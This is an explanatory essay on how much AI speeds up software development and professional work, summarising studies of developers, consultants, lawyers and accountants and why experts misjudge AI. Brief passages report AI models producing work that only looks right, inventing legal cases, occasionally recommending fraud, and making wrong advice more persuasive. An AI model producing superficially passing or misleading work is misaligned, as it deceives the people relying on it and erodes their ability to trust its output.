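AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but it is harder to establish whether it wrote 90% by September 2025. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Cherny uninstalled his code editor because he had not needed it for weeks. But this is a single, atypical case.

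Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code for spring 2026, which allows a rough check of Amodei's prediction. If this was the increase per employee, and each employee still typed as much code as before, AI would have written seven eighths of the total, or 88%, and more if people typed less. So Amodei was probably close to right about his own company, though perhaps a few months early.

The forecast was almost certainly wrong for the industry as a whole. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which summarizes a study of Python code, reports that AI had helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States at the end of 2024. For the forecast to come true, that share would have had to nearly triple within nine months.

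*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm with unlimited AI budgets that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. Even there, the labeled share reached about 90% only in April 2026, and it rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5, when Amodei's six months had already passed. The label may have missed some AI-written code early on, but most companies were probably further behind than this one.

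Amodei also expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do, making the overall design decisions, fitting new code to existing code, and judging whether a design is secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained for them, and that AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

### Why one fast step speeds up the whole so little

Suppose coding makes up 30% of the work on a 100-hour project, and AI makes it five times as fast. The coding now takes six hours instead of 30, but the other work still takes 70. The project takes 76 hours, so it is about 1.3 times as fast. In general,

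overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the time that coding used to take and *s* is how many times as fast it becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but AI can also lengthen them. If review takes 20 of the 70 other hours, and the extra code raises that to 30, the project takes 86 hours and is only 1.16 times as fast. If AI also shortens testing, the gain is larger than the table shows.

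### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remained at each step. They studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They used public records and Microsoft's internal data to identify when each developer started using AI.

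They compared each of these developers with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers active at the same time would have made a poor comparison group, because many who appeared not to use AI may have used it privately.

The study covers autocomplete, such as the early Copilot, and two kinds of agents. "Sync" agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches, and "async" agents work on a task alone and come back with a pull request. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

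| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the increase to 140%, and asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, which are numbered versions that people can install, rose by only 30%.

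Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines what comes from the step before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier step produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, output at the next step grows by a factor of

(θ × *A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly output responds to a small increase in what the earlier step produces, and σ is how easily additional code can replace human effort, with 0 meaning it can't at all. The researchers estimate a σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the code raises output at the next step by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

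The model also implies that a tool helps more if it is used closer to release, because its gains then pass through fewer steps. A tool that made review slightly faster could therefore help more than one that made typing much faster.

Release counts may understate what the developers achieved. A team that releases a new version every month will still release twelve a year, even if each contains twice as many improvements. A developer who puts all the additional work into one project doesn't increase the number of projects. Some of the drop in the table may therefore reflect how people organize their work rather than a bottleneck.

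To see whether more software reached the public, Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But in all four marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, stayed flat or fell. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

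The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may simply take users from an older one.

The developers chose when to start using AI, and some may have started just as they began a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching developers on their activity in the previous 12 weeks, and they tested the method on coding tools without AI. Their 40% estimate for autocomplete is higher than the 26% Cui and colleagues found in company trials, but within the 26% estimate's margin of error. The study by Demirer and colleagues also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

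### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied one such company, which sells a customer support platform to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

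The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. This gave a 1.46-fold increase. But the subtraction also removes any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated review, so they conclude that the true effect is between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, which the researchers think understate a gain that grows with use.

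Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, but most of the gain came as they used it more. The quarter who used it most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. More productive developers may just use AI more, so these differences don't prove that heavier use would help everyone.

The chief technology officer had made the number of pull requests a target, which gave developers a reason to inflate it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased more than new features, but He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

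The company's pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Software took over much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers handled the additional load mostly by approving changes without commenting. AI-labeled changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge.

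The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to change in two years, so He and colleagues can rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow decline.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those created since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects in early 2025. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

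Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is cheap for a useful change, but the study can't show whether the changes were useful. He and colleagues counted code changes, not improvements that customers noticed, and they regard this company as close to a best case.

### What would a maintainer still reject?

Reviewers would be less of a bottleneck if AI wrote code that they could accept without much checking. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a test of this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, published in June. The company worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept. They spent more than 40 hours on each task.

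The maintainers separated "blockers", which would stop them from accepting a change, from lesser faults such as hard-to-read code. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores between zero and 100%, depending on how many of the weighted criteria it meets. Acceptable solutions can also lose points, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the average score.

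Some criteria require that when an AI system fixes a bug and writes a test for it, the test fails on the old code, since a test that passes both before and after the fix does not detect the bug. Others limit which files a solution may change.

In one task, the maintainer wanted a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the rest without it. The output looked the same, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

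Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a good programmer would fix it in both places. Cognition writes that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

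When Cognition released this version, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%. The larger tasks lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Compared with version 1.1 of the test, Opus 5.5 dropped nine points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%.

These scores may soon be out of date. The best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in the first version when Cognition published the test. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% the same month.

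The test may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in those accepted changes, so some human programmers' accepted work would presumably fail too. The models also work alone, without the chance human contributors usually have to revise a change after a reviewer objects. Since Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria are fair.

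### Was writing code ever the hard part?

Many programmers say that writing code was never the hard part of their job. The evidence supports them if they mean that faster coding alone won't produce much more finished software. Amodei's list of the tasks that would remain for programmers has also held up well so far, since specification, design and fit with existing code are close to what the models in FrontierCode still get wrong.

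The evidence gives less support to the belief that AI can't do the hard parts. A step can hold up the work because people are slow at it, even if machines could do it. At the company He and colleagues studied, review became a bottleneck, and within months software was reviewing more pull requests than people were. It is still unknown whether the software reviewed them well enough. A programmer who said in October 2026 that AI often misses unstated requirements was right, but the scores are rising so fast that it is risky to say it always will.

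The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much more software a company produces. At He and colleagues' company, AI's share of pull requests reached about 90%, but output per developer only doubled. If developers had kept writing as many pull requests themselves as before, a 90% AI share would have meant a tenfold increase in output.

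## Can consultants, lawyers and accountants tell which tasks AI does well?

A developer can run a program to see whether it works. Consultants, lawyers and accountants mostly produce documents and advice, and mistakes in these may go unnoticed for months. How much AI helps them therefore depends on whether it can do work that requires judgment and whether they notice when it fails.

### Which legal work seemed safe in 2017?

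By 2015, some commentators expected software to replace most lawyers, while traditionalists thought legal work would always need people. Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, the economist who had co-written *The New Division of Labor*, looked for data. For *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), they drew on interviews with computer scientists, makers of legal software and practicing lawyers. They also obtained law firms' invoices to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015, sorted the hours into 13 kinds of work, and judged how much of lawyers' time the available technology could save on each.

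| Kind of work | Share of hours at the largest firms | Expected saving | Hours saved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents for lawsuits and investigations | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 |
| Analysis and strategy, standard documents such as contracts, due diligence, research, case management | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 |
| Legal writing, advising clients, investigating facts, negotiating, court work, other communication, filing | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 |

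Remus and Levy give the total as 13%, slightly less than the sum of these rounded figures. They expected firms to take about five years to reach it. The percentages are rough because Remus and Levy took the 19% from a study of a bank and the 5% from a study of electronic medical records.

Like Levy and Murnane, they argued that computers need rules, whether written or learned from past cases. In their view, most legal writing was too unstructured for either kind of rule. Lawyers on opposite sides can cite the same precedent, and a good brief may borrow an idea from another area of law. Future of Work Hub (2015) had already reported Levy's opinion that machine learning was far worse at writing a legal memo than at finding relevant documents. Advising, negotiating and appearing in court seemed safe from automation because they require a lawyer to respond to unexpected remarks and read people's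 emotions.

Remus and Levy also found that a task's difficulty for lawyers was a poor guide to its difficulty for computers. Firms gave much of the fact-finding to their newest lawyers, who spent 14% of their billed hours on it, compared with 7% for partners. But software could do little of it, because it involved interviewing people.

### A trial with 758 consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial of a language model in professional work. The researchers tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. They first released their results in September 2023.

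The researchers divided the consultants into two groups, each with a different kind of task. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training, through videos and documents, in how to use it. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their initial skill.

One group of 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release and a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple instructions.

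The other 373 consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interviews included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to give the wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and files.

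| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe project** | | | |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand recommendation** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% higher. The quality gain was 40% in the 2023 version, which Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, described on his blog One Useful Thing. Design students with footwear experience found gains of 36% to 39% when they graded all 18 answers, so the higher ratings don't seem to come from business students being easily impressed by AI's writing. But when the design students rated only the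 creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%.

On the brand recommendation, AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 16% to 35%. The chance of a correct solution fell by 19 percentage points, which the paper's abstract misreports as 19%. The consultants could have ignored the AI, and they had good reasons to answer correctly. BCG told the supervisors of the top 20% how well those consultants had done, and the bottom 5% lost credit that counted toward their bonus.

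The training may have made consultants less accurate. Those who received it finished faster than those who had only GPT-4 and were right less often, though the evidence for the difference in accuracy is weak.

Wrong answers also became more convincing with AI. Among the consultants who chose the wrong brand, graders rated the reasoning of those with AI 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than the reasoning of those without it. The graders did not know which brand was correct. A manager who received only the finished recommendation could also have had trouble recognizing that it was wrong.

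### What "jagged frontier" means

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. In 2023, for example, language models were good at generating ideas but could fail at basic arithmetic. People who judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for themselves will therefore trust AI with some tasks it does badly and avoid using it for some it does well.

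The trial supports only part of this account. It shows that AI can mislead skilled consultants on a familiar type of problem. But no consultant did both the shoe project and the brand recommendation, so the trial doesn't show that AI's success on one task made them trust it too much on the next.

The study also can't show how often such problems occur in consulting. The researchers looked for an assignment that people would do well and GPT-4 would do badly, adjusted it over several rounds of testing, and used only that one. The participants were early in their careers, and more senior consultants might have found the mistake.

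AI can do much more of this work now than it could then. *APEX-Agents* tests AI on consulting, investment banking and corporate law assignments that take people several hours and require using several office applications. The test comes from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts' work. By fall 2026, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had scored 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. A consultant who still avoids giving AI a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes because of what happened in 2023 is relying on old evidence.

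However, AI still fails at many professional tasks. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test in *GDPx* that covers law, finance and fields such as chip design and biology, chosen because they expected the most advanced AI to be especially valuable there. The best model scored only 12%. The two scores don't contradict each other, because the tests contain different tasks, but a lawyer can't tell from either whether AI will handle a particular contract.

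### Law students with older and newer tools

Lawyers had an early warning about trusting AI's work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention lawyers in New York who filed briefs citing six cases that did not exist. Language models can invent cases that seem real until someone looks them up.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students consistently much faster, but it improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and not on every task. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most.

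Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) tested two newer kinds of tool in a second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Vincent AI, made by the legal research company vLex, looks up relevant legal sources and then bases its answer on them, which should make invented cases less likely. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, but unlike Vincent it is not connected to a legal library.

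According to Michigan Law (2025), the researchers recruited 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota and developed six tasks with help from working lawyers. The tasks included writing an email to a client, drafting a contract or a memo, and analyzing a complaint. The researchers randomly assigned each student two tasks to do without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

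Both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work. According to LawNext (2025), the researchers called this the first empirical evidence that AI can consistently improve both the quality and speed of lawyers' work across a range of realistic assignments. Experienced lawyers may gain less than the students did. The two trials used different students and tasks, so better tools may not explain the whole difference between their results.

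In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz argues that the important comparison is between lawyers who use AI and similar lawyers who don't, and that people had been wrong to focus on whether AI could do legal tasks by itself. His comparison is the right one for a lawyer deciding whether to use a tool, but AI's unaided performance still matters to a client deciding whether to do without a lawyer.

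Lawyers may also lose skills if AI does their thinking for them. In April 2026, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published a randomized trial on AI and human legal reasoning with about 100 law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The description of a podcast episode with Schwarcz, Between the Briefs' *Questioning Everything We Think We Know About AI in Law*, mentions "surprising findings about sustained cognitive benefits" from his research. Such benefits would be good news, but a podcast description is weak evidence for them.

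### Experienced accountants gained more

Accounting seems easier to automate than consulting or law because much of it is assigning transactions to the right category. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. A company that sells AI-based accounting software supplied the firms' data.

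Accountants who used AI provided 55% more client support per week. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or almost three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to more valuable work, such as communicating with clients. CFO Dive also reports that firms using AI closed their books 7.5 days sooner.

AI probably doesn't account for all of these figures. The firms chose whether to adopt it, and well-run or growing firms may have been more likely to do so. Choi and Xie acknowledged this problem when they registered a plan for an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do set tasks, some with AI and some without.

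The accountants did foresee one weakness, since 62% of those surveyed were concerned about errors and inaccuracies. Finding a particular error is harder than worrying about errors in general, though. The software indicated how confident it was in its answers. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants tended to step in when its confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept even answers the software had marked as uncertain. As a result, the junior staff gained less from AI.

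This is the opposite of what happened in customer support, where new and less skilled agents gained the most. The BCG consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand also improved more on the shoe project, although the upper half improved considerably too. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a contrasting study of small businesses in Kenya, in which strong entrepreneurs benefited from AI's advice and weak ones tended to do worse when they followed it.

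One explanation is that novices gain most when AI's suggestions are usually good, because following them improves their work. When the suggestions are often wrong, a worker needs enough experience to reject the bad ones. The studies aren't fully comparable, since the accounting study looked at seniority, while the BCG trial measured performance on a practice assignment. But they suggest that a firm shouldn't assume AI will let it replace senior staff with beginners.

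### Comparing AI's work with an expert's

In all these studies, a person worked with the AI, whereas OpenAI's GDPval test compares work that AI produced alone with work by an experienced professional. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited experts with an average of 14 years' experience, some of whom had worked for firms such as PwC and White & Case. The experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, and a task would take an expert about seven hours on average.

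Other experts in the same occupation compared the deliverables for 220 of the tasks without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also disagreed with one another in 29% of cases, so part of any model's score depends on the experts' taste.

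GPT-5 followed instructions better than the other models and made few errors of fact or calculation, but it lost many comparisons because its files looked bad. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Prompting it to check its files removed the squares, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors. Someone who expected AI to format a report easily and struggle with the analysis would often have checked the analysis when the problems were in the formatting.

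Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were when its deliverable had lost to a human's. The experts called the work "acceptable but subpar" in almost half of the ratings and preferred GPT-5's version in 23%. In the remaining 29% or so, they judged the work unfit for use. This includes about 3% of all the ratings, in which they called it catastrophic because, for example, it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables was catastrophic by this standard.

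### What it is worth to know in advance

GDPval also shows how much time professionals could save if they knew where AI would succeed. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task, and checking a model's attempt took 109 minutes. If the expert tries AI once and redoes the work when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

AI's time + checking time + (1 − *w*) × expert's own time

where *w* is the share of tasks on which AI's work is good enough. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and Patwardhan and colleagues used a *w* of 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than without AI.

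Suppose the expert could tell beforehand which 39% of tasks GPT-5 would do well, and used it only for those. Even if the expert checked everything GPT-5 produced, the average time would fall to about 291 minutes, a saving of 28%. More than half of the possible saving would thus come from knowing when to use the tool.

GPT-4o, a weaker model, produced good enough work only 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tried it on every task would take about 15% longer than one who never used it. The 15% is a calculation, and nobody timed experts who worked this way. The actual loss could be smaller, since experts may get faster at checking with practice, and repairing a flawed draft may take less time than starting again.

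### What a test of finished documents leaves out

The GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary files, while real clients often don't know what they need. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find certain data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

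Clients may also fail to ask the right question. The data company Surge AI built a tax test around this problem, with 50 simulated cases and 1,789 files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (October 2026) gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so selling after that could cost her much more in tax.

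A company picked this one example to illustrate its own test, so it doesn't show how often AI misses such things. But it resembles a weakness that Remus and Levy described in 2017. They divided due diligence, the investigation of a company before a deal, into a search for known kinds of clauses and a search for surprises. They thought software could do much of the first, but that the second required a lawyer's common sense.

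GDPval also excludes tasks that involve talking with other people, depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, or require confidential personal data or a company's own software. At the largest law firms in Remus and Levy's data, advising clients, negotiating, investigating facts, court work and other communication took up about 44% of billed hours. Some of that work is preparation that a lawyer does alone, but GDPval excludes much of the rest.

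The test also gives every lost comparison the same weight, however serious the consequences would be. In practice, the professional who signs the advice may be liable for the damage it causes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be extremely expensive in some fields.

### Which professional tasks were wrongly thought safe?

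Remus and Levy were right that the software of 2017 could not write a good legal argument. They thought this was because legal writing lacked the structure a computer needs, but that explanation turned out to be wrong. By 2025, AI was helping law students write better memos and emails to clients. Levy and Murnane had made the same mistake about legal briefs.

The 13% estimate concerns the hours that firms need if the amount of legal work stays the same, so students' better memos don't refute it. Checking it would require comparing the firms' invoices with later ones and separating the effect of software from changes in demand.

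**Ideas and persuasion.** Frey and Osborne expected people to keep doing creative and persuasive work. In 2023, GPT-4 improved consultants' performance on both kinds of task. It also made their wrong recommendations more persuasive, so a well-argued document is no longer good evidence that its author understands the problem.

The evidence on advice and judgment is mixed. AI can often give correct advice when a client asks a clear question and supplies the right documents. People who said it would miss what the client forgot to mention were right about GPT-5 in 2025, and Surge AI's example suggests that AI could still miss such things in late 2026. The belief that clients need a person to negotiate for them or reassure them remains mostly untested, because these studies measured written work.

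Accountants were right to expect errors from AI, and senior accountants were fairly good at dealing with them. But their software showed when its confidence was low. The consultants at BCG used a tool that worked like ChatGPT, which gives right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, and more than a third of them recommended the wrong brand.

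## Why do people who know the work misjudge what AI can do?

Recruiters expected AI to interview worse than it did. Developers thought it was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation from it. Distrust of machines could explain the recruiters' mistake and faith in machines could explain the other two, but neither could explain all three. Eight narrower explanations are more promising, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

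| Explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI | Strong, from experiments |
| People can't state the rules they follow, so they think no machine can learn them | Strong for some economists' published forecasts, little for practitioners |
| Saving effort feels like saving time | Strong that people overestimate the time saved, weak that effort is the reason |
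| People judge AI by the last system they tried | Moderate: they drop a machine after errors, but it is unclear for how long |
| AI experts don't know the job, and practitioners don't know the technology | Moderate: the two groups disagree, but it is often unclear who is right |
| Pride, fear and commercial interest bend the answers | Weak: these affect what people want more clearly than what they believe |
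| People imagine AI copying their own method | Only plausible |
| People judge by the hardest case | Only plausible |

### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have had about a billion years of evolution to perfect seeing and moving, so these feel easy, while abstract thought is so recent that people are still bad at it.

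If he was right, people who judge a task's difficulty for a machine by its difficulty for themselves will often be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people do judge this way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools, measured how many people got each one wrong, and gave the same problems to ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

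The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. Difficulty should not have affected their predictions about ChatGPT at all, but it affected them about half as much as it affected predictions about a person. Participants also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

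The same habit can make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human was right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything, apparently because they thought anything that could beat people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other humanlike features, that share fell to 15%.

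Other experiments support this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalize from success or failure on one question to performance on others. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

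These participants were not judging their own jobs, so the experiments show a general habit but not how strongly it affects a lawyer or a recruiter. The habit also can't explain why people thought upset customers need a human agent. Most people find it easy to sound sympathetic, so the habit would have led them to expect AI to manage it too.

It would be no better to assume the opposite, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, an idea known as Moravec's paradox. According to the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely discuss such tasks because they find them uninteresting. When these tasks are left out, the rest seem to confirm the paradox. Recognizing objects was a standard example of a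 task that is easy for people and hard for machines until around 2012, when AI suddenly became much better at it. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people, whereas the paradox predicts that it would do better on the harder ones.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can ride a bicycle, tell a joke or recognize an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to explain how. This made such tasks difficult to automate, because a programmer could not write down steps that nobody could describe. The economist David Autor called this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox."

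Levy and Murnane reasoned this way about legal briefs in 2005, as did Remus and Levy in 2017. The reasoning was sound for software that people program step by step, but a language model learns from examples. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, wrote that AI's strengths are "precisely the inverse" of those of earlier computers, because it is good at picking up tacit knowledge and unreliable with facts and numbers. The customer support tool, for example, picked up tacit knowledge by learning the best agents' habits from their chats.

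But a model can learn unspoken knowledge only if people have left examples of it. Skilled support agents' habits were visible in thousands of recorded chats. The developers in METR's first trial knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the model could not learn them. Practitioners who say their work resists automation because it depends on unwritten knowledge may therefore be right, especially if they do it in conversation or by hand.

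This explanation fits the economists well because they published their reasoning. It is less clear how many practitioners think this way. A recruiter may believe AI interviews badly just because she has heard it interrupt someone.

### Less effort but hardly less time

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured time and effort separately in three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks were small, such as naming an Olympic medalist or adding 27 and 56. One group predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need. Participants in another group were randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without a chatbot.

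| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Seconds saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Effort without AI, on a seven-point scale | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People accurately estimated how long they would take on their own but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, largely because writing prompts took so long. Participants spent more time writing prompts than waiting for and reading the answers, although they copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions.

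AI clearly reduced effort and hardly reduced time, which fits the idea that people mistake saved effort for saved time. But the people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so how easy the tasks felt cannot have misled them directly. They may have remembered how easy AI had made other work, or thought of how fast a chatbot writes and forgotten the time spent typing.

The third study provides better evidence that using AI misleads people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to do two tasks with or without AI. Afterwards, those who had used AI were more convinced that it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. In the first study, however, participants who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, so AI doesn't always make work feel easier.

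Tasks that take a minute or two don't represent a lawyer's week well, because writing a prompt matters much less when the work takes hours. The developers in METR's study made the same kind of mistake on tasks of an hour or more, but they disagreed about whether AI had saved them effort.

### Giving up on a machine after it errs

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop relying on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a person. In the best-known experiments, by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, people became more reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts after watching it make forecasts. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this happened even when people saw the algorithm beat a human forecaster.

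People also lose confidence in AI faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that this happens regardless of how serious the mistake is, and that experts in a field are often more averse to AI than non-experts are.

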